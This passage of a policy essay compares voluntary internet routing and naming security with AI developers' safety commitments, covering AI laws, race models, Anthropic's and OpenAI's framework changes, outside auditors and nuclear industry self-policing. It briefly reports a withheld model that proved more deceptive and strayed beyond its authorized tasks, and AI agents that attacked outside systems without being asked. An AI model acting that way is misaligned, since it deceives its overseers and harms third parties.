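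The law requires carriers to ensure that any interception on their switching premises is legally authorized. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had to prevent all unauthorized interception, including by foreign hackers. They were unlikely to manage that without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and fixing known flaws. The ruling covered the whole company, not just the switches, because an attacker can reach the switches through an office computer or a supplier. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would require a wide range of communications companies to write and carry out security plans.

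Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, defended the ruling. In November 2025 the agency rescinded the ruling and withdrew the proposed rules, with one commissioner dissenting. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives legal and practical reasons. The legal reasons were that the 1994 law concerned wiretaps in one part of a network, and that the FCC could enforce it only after making rules with public comment, which it had not done. The practical reasons were that the ruling was vague, did not respond to the actual threat, and undermined cooperation with carriers. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025), Carr said that cybersecurity officials in the Biden administration had thought the ruling would be counterproductive.

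In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments to fix known flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, close unnecessary outbound connections, search more actively for intruders, and share more information with the government and each other.

The legal objections look strong, but the practical ones are much less convincing. By the FCC's own account, the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the ruling told carriers to fix. Voluntary standards had been available for years. The order notes that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile have said their practices align with a federal security framework, and it cites an industry filing from 2022, two years before the break-ins came to light.

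The carriers' new promises don't show that voluntary measures were enough either. The associations described them in a letter of October 2025, while the ruling was still in force and they were asking the FCC to remove it, so they had a strong reason to look diligent. They also said that carriers took these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and the order sets no standard for outsiders to judge whether a carrier has kept its promises. With the ruling gone, carriers are under less pressure to keep them.

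In August 2025, however, the same FCC required undersea cable operators to write and carry out plans for managing cybersecurity risks. Its objection was to broad duties with an uncertain legal basis, which leaves room for narrower ones.

### What separated the duties that worked

Mandates made the most difference for federal agencies, which had no commercial reason to act. Whether private networks needed one depends on how long the public can wait for them to adopt the protocol. Outside China, coverage has been growing by about five points a year. At that pace, covering the remaining 37% of addresses would take about seven years, though the last holders will probably move more slowly. Seven years may be acceptable for a protocol that prevents occasional outages, but it would not be for a practice meant to prevent a catastrophe.

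Deadlines did little by themselves. The agencies ignored the American one, and the Dutch rule had almost no effect for two years. Both eventually worked because anyone with an internet connection can test whether a domain has a valid signature. Journalists, researchers and registries could publish the failures, and auditors could ask about them. The registries' discounts had also mainly improved what the registries measured. A requirement to write a plan is harder to test, because a thin plan satisfies it as well as a thorough one.

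Both mandates that took effect were about signing. No government in these cases required a network to check other people's routes or filter forged source addresses, so the cases don't show whether a mandate can overcome free riding, the problem that most needs one.

### Which AI promises are now law

Several promises that AI developers made in 2023 and 2024 are now legal duties, at least for the largest companies. Some require a company only to publish a policy or report an event, while others require it to meet a safety standard set by the legislature or by the company itself.

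| Law or code | What developers must publish or report | What standard they must meet |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Technical documents, a summary of training data, serious incidents | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it adequately |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign its safety chapter | A safety framework and a report on each model, both for the regulator | Proceed only if risks are acceptable under the company's own criteria |
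| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents | Follow the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework, serious incidents | Follow the company's own framework |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce risks at the European level. They must also report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Two of the White House promises, to attack one's own models and to protect model weights, are now law in Europe.

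These duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not penalize a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test models itself or through appointed experts. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

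The Act doesn't define how much testing or security is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides some of that detail. It works rather like the Dutch comply-or-explain rule, in that a company can either follow the Code or show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both companies.

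California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires AI developers to publish information. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those that also earn more than $500 million a year have the heaviest duties, and must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may rewrite it, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

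Like the FCC's routing proposal, SB 53 lets each company write its own plan, but it is considerably stronger because the plans are public and breaking one is itself an offence. A company can still comply by promising little and doing little. If it has already promised a lot, perhaps to impress customers or staff, it now risks a penalty for failing to do what it promised, which gives it a new reason to promise less next time.

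California's penalty is small, at up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least fifteen times as much. Delaying a single model could easily cost a leading developer more than California's fine, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait.

Outsiders can check some of these duties much more easily than others. They can see whether a company has a framework, just as they can see whether a domain is signed, but not whether the company's security is adequate or whether it tested a model as carefully as it says. The Commission's power to conduct its own examinations of models therefore matters more than the size of its fines. Those examinations could check compliance, as simple online tests did for DNSSEC, but only if the Commission has staff who understand the models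 and uses the power regularly.

The promise to withhold a dangerous model has the weakest legal backing. Developers that signed the EU Code's safety chapter have agreed not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, but they write the criteria and make the first judgment. The Commission can order a model off the European market, though usually after its release. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban.

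## What happens to a promise when rivals do not match it?

A network that starts checking routes pays for the work and may drop a few legitimate routes, but its rivals gain little because their own service gets no better. In the simulation by Gill and colleagues, an adopter could even take traffic from them. But an AI developer that holds back a model for three months gives its rivals three months to sell a better one. They can win its customers, spend the revenue on their next models, and use the models they already have to speed up their own research. A player that adopted alone in the five-network game lost only part of what it had spent, while a developer that keeps a promise alone can also lose its place among the leaders.

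### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

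A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important quantity, µ, measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

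Suppose µ and e both equal 1, and two companies, A and B, know neither their own capability nor each other's. If both are fully safe, each has an even chance of winning and a payoff of 0.5. If A cuts its safety to 0.8, its score rises by 0.2. B then wins only if its capability exceeds A's by more than 0.2, which has a probability of 0.8² / 2, or 32%. A has a 68% chance of winning with an AI that works 80% of the time, so its payoff rises slightly to 0.544, while B's falls to 0.32.

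| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 68% | 0.54 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 41% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 56% |

B recovers some of its loss by cutting its own safety to 0.7, and A then has a reason to cut again. The process stops when both are at 0.5, because a company that cut further would lose more from the added risk than it would gain from the added speed. Neither company wanted a disaster, and both would have been twice as well off if they had stayed fully safe.

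Teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds an ε chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams are fully safe.

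Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
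| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, a narrow lead is dangerous when both sides can see how narrow it is. Suppose everyone knows that A is 0.2 more capable than B, and that enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.3, B could overtake it by choosing one just below 0.1, and B would do so because even a small chance of success is better than losing. A therefore can't go above 0.2 without letting B overtake it. If that is right, public rankings that show which company is ahead may encourage companies to neglect safety, at least when they care a lot about who wins.

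Nobody has measured e or µ for the AI industry, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which teams cannot respond to each other's choices. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. The paper uses the model to study a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit. In the model, such a promise would lower e, because winning would bring less advantage over losing.

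### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust (it expects the others to cooperate), shared upside (everyone gains a lot if all cooperate), shared downside (everyone loses a lot if nobody does), low exposure (it loses little by cooperating alone) and low advantage (it gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation).

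Suppose each company in the two-company race can choose only between a safety level of 1 and one of 0.8. If B stays at 1, A gets 0.544 by cutting to 0.8 and 0.5 by staying at 1. If both cut, each gets 0.4, but A would get only 0.32 by staying at 1 while B cut. A does better by cutting in either case, so trusting B to stay safe gives A no reason to do the same.

Now suppose that customers or courts impose a penalty of 0.06 on a company that cuts corners. If B stays safe, A does better to stay safe too, since cutting corners would bring only 0.484. If B cuts corners, A still does better to cut them, which brings 0.34 rather than 0.32. A should now stay safe if it thinks B is at least 56% likely to do the same. So trust helps only after something else has reduced the advantage of cutting corners, though a small penalty can be enough.

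Askell and colleagues thought that some of the obstacles were mistaken beliefs. In their view, people focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what everyone stands to gain or lose, and overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. Correcting those beliefs would reduce enmity without any change in the technology.

Later models reach different results mainly because they make different assumptions about who an accident harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety save money and move faster through a series of development rounds, but they alone bear the risk, so a large enough risk gives a selfish developer a reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that everyone shares the catastrophe and that the winner gains a big advantage. A company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway then faces the danger whether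 it races or not. The players race however large the catastrophe is, because the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting.

Others deny that racing benefits the racer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to build AI with general human-level abilities. It argues that people overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about beliefs. In almost any of these models, a company will race if it thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

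### The escape clause in OpenAI's framework

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

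The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that helps novices build biological weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. OpenAI could therefore meet the condition most easily in the situation the clause describes, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had. The duty to announce the change is probably the stronger protection, because a company that lowers its safeguards has to say so while people are still alarmed about its rival.

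Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in February 2025, has a broader version of the same idea. It recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy had a narrower exception. The company envisaged substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up its models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, the main rule committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

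Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not steal or misuse the model. The policy says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

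Its main reason resembles the race model. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic gave other reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle this, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards might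 also be impossible for any one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had written that its highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition explains only part of the decision, because a company with no rivals would still have had unclear thresholds and security standards that nobody could meet. But it does explain why Anthropic weakened the commitment instead of keeping it and accepting a long pause.

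Anthropic withdrew the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025 for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. It had been able to maintain those safeguards on its own, but competition threatened the part of the policy that might one day have stopped it from building its next model.

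Any leading developer could argue that a pause would let less careful companies take the lead. This is a weakness in the argument, because if all of them believed it, nobody would pause however dangerous the models became. A company can justify continuing on these grounds only if it is more careful than the ones that would overtake it and its presence at the front makes the others safer.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a public attack on this reasoning in November 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control but "races to build it first", and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who is known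 for wanting AI to develop faster.

The word "quietly" is unfair, because the company published its reasons at length on the day of the change. The rest of the charge is harder to dismiss, because the company plainly promises less under the new policy than it did under the old one. But the statement does not address Anthropic's central claim, that a pause by one company alone would make the world less safe. A reader who accepts that claim could agree with every fact in the statement and still think the company was right.

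The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic began selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion, the largest such offering ever. Investors may have known about the weaker promise and not cared, or may even have preferred it. Either way, the risk of losing money or reputation doesn't seem to give a company a strong reason to keep a promise to pause.

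### Promises that survived

The promise made at Seoul to publish a safety framework has held up better. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one by December 2025, and none withdrew its framework because the other six had not published theirs. Publishing takes little effort and gives rivals no lead, so a company has no strong reason to stop when a rival doesn't do the same.

The frameworks were weakest on halting development, the commitment that most disadvantages a company if its rivals do not match it. A third of the frameworks that METR compared set no conditions under which the company would halt.

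On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. In November OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

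OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is the best evidence against the race model, under which a leading company would release its AI model and accept the risk. But this decision was easier than a pause would be. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, about a month after the shelved model's planned release.

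OpenAI's rivals were also promising restraint at the time. On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because a swarm of its AI agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without being asked to. The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release voluntarily. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if its rivals refused to slow down and the model endangered only outsiders.

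### "We will if others do"

If companies break promises because they fear being the only ones to keep them, they could instead promise to act only when their rivals do. Anthropic's policy now contains "competitor-contingent commitments" of this kind, which are meant to keep the company in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

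A conditional promise can change the race even without a penalty. In the two-company example, suppose B promises to stay fully safe as long as A does, and to cut its safety to 0.8 if it catches A cutting. A gets 0.5 if it stays safe. If it cuts, it gets 0.544 when B fails to notice and 0.4 when B notices in time. A therefore does better by staying safe if B has more than a 31% chance of catching it before the race is over. B's information can be imperfect, but it has to arrive before the finished model goes on sale, while B can still respond.

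It also matters what happens to a promise when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place until the company has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous, so they stay in force while it is unsure. Anthropic's commitments take effect only once the company is confident that its rivals are complying. If every developer set that condition and none knew what the others were doing, none would act, even if all were sincere.

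How much a company could learn about its rivals depends on the promise:

| Promise | What rivals would need to observe | Can they see it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document | Yes |
| Hold back a model until its safeguards are ready | That the model exists, and what its safeguards can stop | Only partly, since a safety delay can look like an ordinary one |
| Protect model weights to an agreed standard | The company's internal security | No, and describing it in detail could help thieves |
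| Limit how fast AI improves AI | How much research the models do, and with how much computing power | No, and companies treat it as a trade secret |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step way around this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). First, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in that order, but Amodei regards the first as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would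 follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The race model gives a reason to use outside evaluators. B needs to know how safe A is being, but the danger grows if B also learns how capable A is. An evaluator could report on A's safety without revealing its capabilities, but in practice the two are hard to separate. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and had no veto over their analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information "could accelerate other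 AI developers".

That is a sensible precaution in a race, and METR did disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. But a rival deciding whether to slow down has to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. This assessment was about speed, the hardest subject to report on without helping competitors. An evaluator checking whether a company had run its promised tests could probably publish much more.

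OpenAI's version of the promise turned out narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less access than Altman had pledged. METR's first assessment covers only one training run, although it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

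OpenAI and Anthropic made what sounded like the same promise, and two months later there is already a dispute over whether OpenAI has matched Anthropic. A conditional promise needs a definition of matching that both sides accept before either relies on the promise.

The White House has tried to get AI companies to agree to some common terms. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and in December they agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have held a meeting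 of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Shared dates help because every signatory will be able to see in January whether the others have hired an auditor. However, the accord remains voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so one could meet every deadline with standards much weaker than its rivals'.

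The accord also covers only six companies. Amazon and Microsoft signed at Seoul but have not signed this accord, and neither has any Chinese developer. A conditional promise fails if even one strong competitor stays outside and the others think it will overtake them. Amodei proposes asking for less at first. He thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and would find it much harder to agree on a limit to the speed of self-improving AI. He argues that even with that limit, they would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" if it only slowed progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast.

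The two-company race supports the idea of starting small. In the version with a penalty of 0.06, A had to be 56% confident that B would stay safe, because A got 0.32 from staying safe alone and 0.34 if both cut safety. If a milder commitment raised A's result from staying safe alone to 0.33 and left the other figures unchanged, A would need to be only 38% confident.

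## How far does the comparison hold?

The AI promises and the protocols share one basic problem, which is that a company pays for a precaution that mostly benefits other people. But they differ in at least six ways that affect whether companies will take the precaution voluntarily:

| Feature | Routing and naming | Leading AI developers | Effect on voluntary adoption in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Tens of thousands of networks | About a dozen companies | Easier, though each holdout matters more |
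| Network effect | Strong for DNSSEC and path security | Only for a few practices, such as marking content | Harder, because early adopters rarely pull in the rest |
| Can outsiders measure compliance? | Signing, yes; checking, roughly | Published documents, yes; tests and security, no | Harder |
| Is the standard settled? | Yes, since 2013 for route checking | No | Harder |
| Does adopting slow the product? | Hardly | Often, and rivals gain from the delay | Harder |
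| Can anyone undo a failure? | Usually, within hours | Not always | More reason to adopt, but less time to do it |

Most of the differences count against AI. The small number of companies is the one clear advantage, and it is a large one.

### A dozen companies

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects that a self-regulatory body for leading AI developers would have perhaps a dozen members. FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, has more than 3,000. A dozen companies can negotiate in one room, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that whatever the leading firms adopt is likely to become the benchmark for everyone else. Similarly, China's signing campaign went quickly because a few carriers made most of the changes.

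That advantage lasts only while the dangerous abilities stay with the dozen leading companies. In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld pointed out that the domain name system has a single root that everyone needs, which gives whoever runs it some control over everyone else. AI has no such root. If a model's weights are free to download, people can copy it, retrain it and run it on their own hardware, whatever the leading companies have agreed.

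AI developers also depend on each other less than networks do. They "don't need interoperability standards to function", according to the CircleID post. A network has to exchange routes with others, which may reject its announcements if it ignores common practice. An AI model works just as well whatever rival developers think of its safety tests.

### What outsiders can measure

Anyone can download the signed routing records and compare them with public routing data, so Testart and colleagues could measure Lumen's signing without asking Lumen for anything. The result is also hard to dispute, because the standard defines what counts as Valid.

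Some routing protections are harder to measure, because a network can look protected when its supplier is doing the checking. AI safety commitments also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework. But to judge whether it tested a model properly, an outsider would need to know which version it tested, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, what it found and what it did next.

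*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers do give assessors more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes. If a developer runs twenty tests, fails ten and hires an auditor to review the ten it passed, the auditor's report would mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true.

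Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and so would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Two companies could both hire an auditor by the 31 December deadline and get assessments of very different quality.

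A better contract would solve only part of the problem, because nobody has settled what an auditor should measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the right measure is more contested in AI than in clinical trials or civil aviation. It also describes an audit before release as "a moving target" because AI changes so quickly. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* similarly reports that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

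Anyone can check a public signature in routing, but an AI audit requires people to trust the auditor instead of the developer. This helps only if the auditor would lose more by missing a problem than by annoying the client paying for the audit.

### Fifteen years of adoption

The registries issued the first RPKI certificates in 2011. Signed records covered 12% of IPv4 address blocks by January 2019 and 52% by August 2024. About 70% of blocks had a Valid route by September 2026. If an AI safety practice promised in July 2023 spread at the same pace, it would reach 12% adoption around 2031, half around 2037 and 70% around 2039.

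Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI becomes much more capable, and forecasters disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. These milestones differ somewhat, but the forecasts are still more than a decade apart.

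By the date in the earlier forecast, the AI practice would have spread about as far as route signing had in 2015, when records covered less than 12% of blocks. By Erdil's median date, it would just have passed 70%. The internet's pace might be acceptable for that date, but relying on a voluntary process would still mean accepting a lot of risk. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, in which case the practice would spread far too late.

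The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI, because a dozen companies can move faster than tens of thousands of networks. The number of frontier safety frameworks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve in December 2025. Much of the delay in adopting routing security came from old address records, legal terms and neglect, which have no close equivalent in AI.

However, AI developers still have to work out which tests and safeguards are adequate, and having fewer companies doesn't make that research much quicker. The spread of frameworks may therefore be a poor guide to how soon developers will have safeguards that work.

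### How nuclear operators policed one another

The public can't see inside a nuclear power plant, but American operators found a way to inspect one another. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied nuclear power and aviation because industry groups had been key to improving safety in both. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be important in AI too. The nuclear case is encouraging, but the industry had a lot of help.

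A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and that December the nuclear power industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and one or two more writing up and reviewing the results. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors. The others were on loan from the industry and could not come from the utility under inspection.

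INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggered a shutdown. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president read them out privately to all 26 chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Peer pressure worked without public measurement because the people whose opinion mattered knew the results.

The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure by charging lower premiums to the sites with the best grades. INPO membership was voluntary in law, but leaving was hardly practical, because a utility that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight and would probably have put its cover at risk.

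The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with letters, meetings and more inspections, but was not satisfied with the response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes this as the moment when INPO gained its standing in the industry, nearly nine years after it was founded.

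INPO seems to have worked. The commission credits it with helping to make plants safer and more efficient, and emergency shutdowns became much less frequent. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). But INPO and the NRC were working on the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone. Utilities also had an unusually strong financial incentive to improve safety. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that prevented one saved itself that money.

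### Self-policing without a regulator

Industries that policed themselves without a strong regulator did worse. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the damage from a fall in house prices. American electricity companies managed their toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

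Offshore drilling gives the best comparison, because many of the same companies work on both sides of the Atlantic. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill attributes the gap to different safety cultures and regulatory systems. One industry representative told the commission that the safety standards proposed by the American oil industry's trade association, which was also its main lobbyist, had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

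Civil aviation combined public oversight with private expertise. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight fell about thirtyfold. Airlines and manufacturers had a strong motive to improve safety, since only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. The Federal Aviation Administration let manufacturers' own engineers approve some technical data on its behalf. The commission praised this arrangement in 2011, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 raised serious doubts about how far a regulator should rely on it.

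### Does AI have the same conditions?

One operator's accident could hurt every nuclear operator. The commission notes that Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than thirty years. Devanney, writing on a personal blog, adds that a federal liability law had in effect made the plants insure one another. A utility that helped a badly run plant was therefore protecting its own business.

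AI developers share some of this exposure. A serious accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House meeting that produced the accord was meant to address Americans' fears about AI in general. But an AI company may also gain customers when a rival has a scandal. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could share methods without helping a competitor. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies would open their rigs to one another so readily, because inspectors might learn trade secrets. AI developers probably have even more trade secrets to protect.

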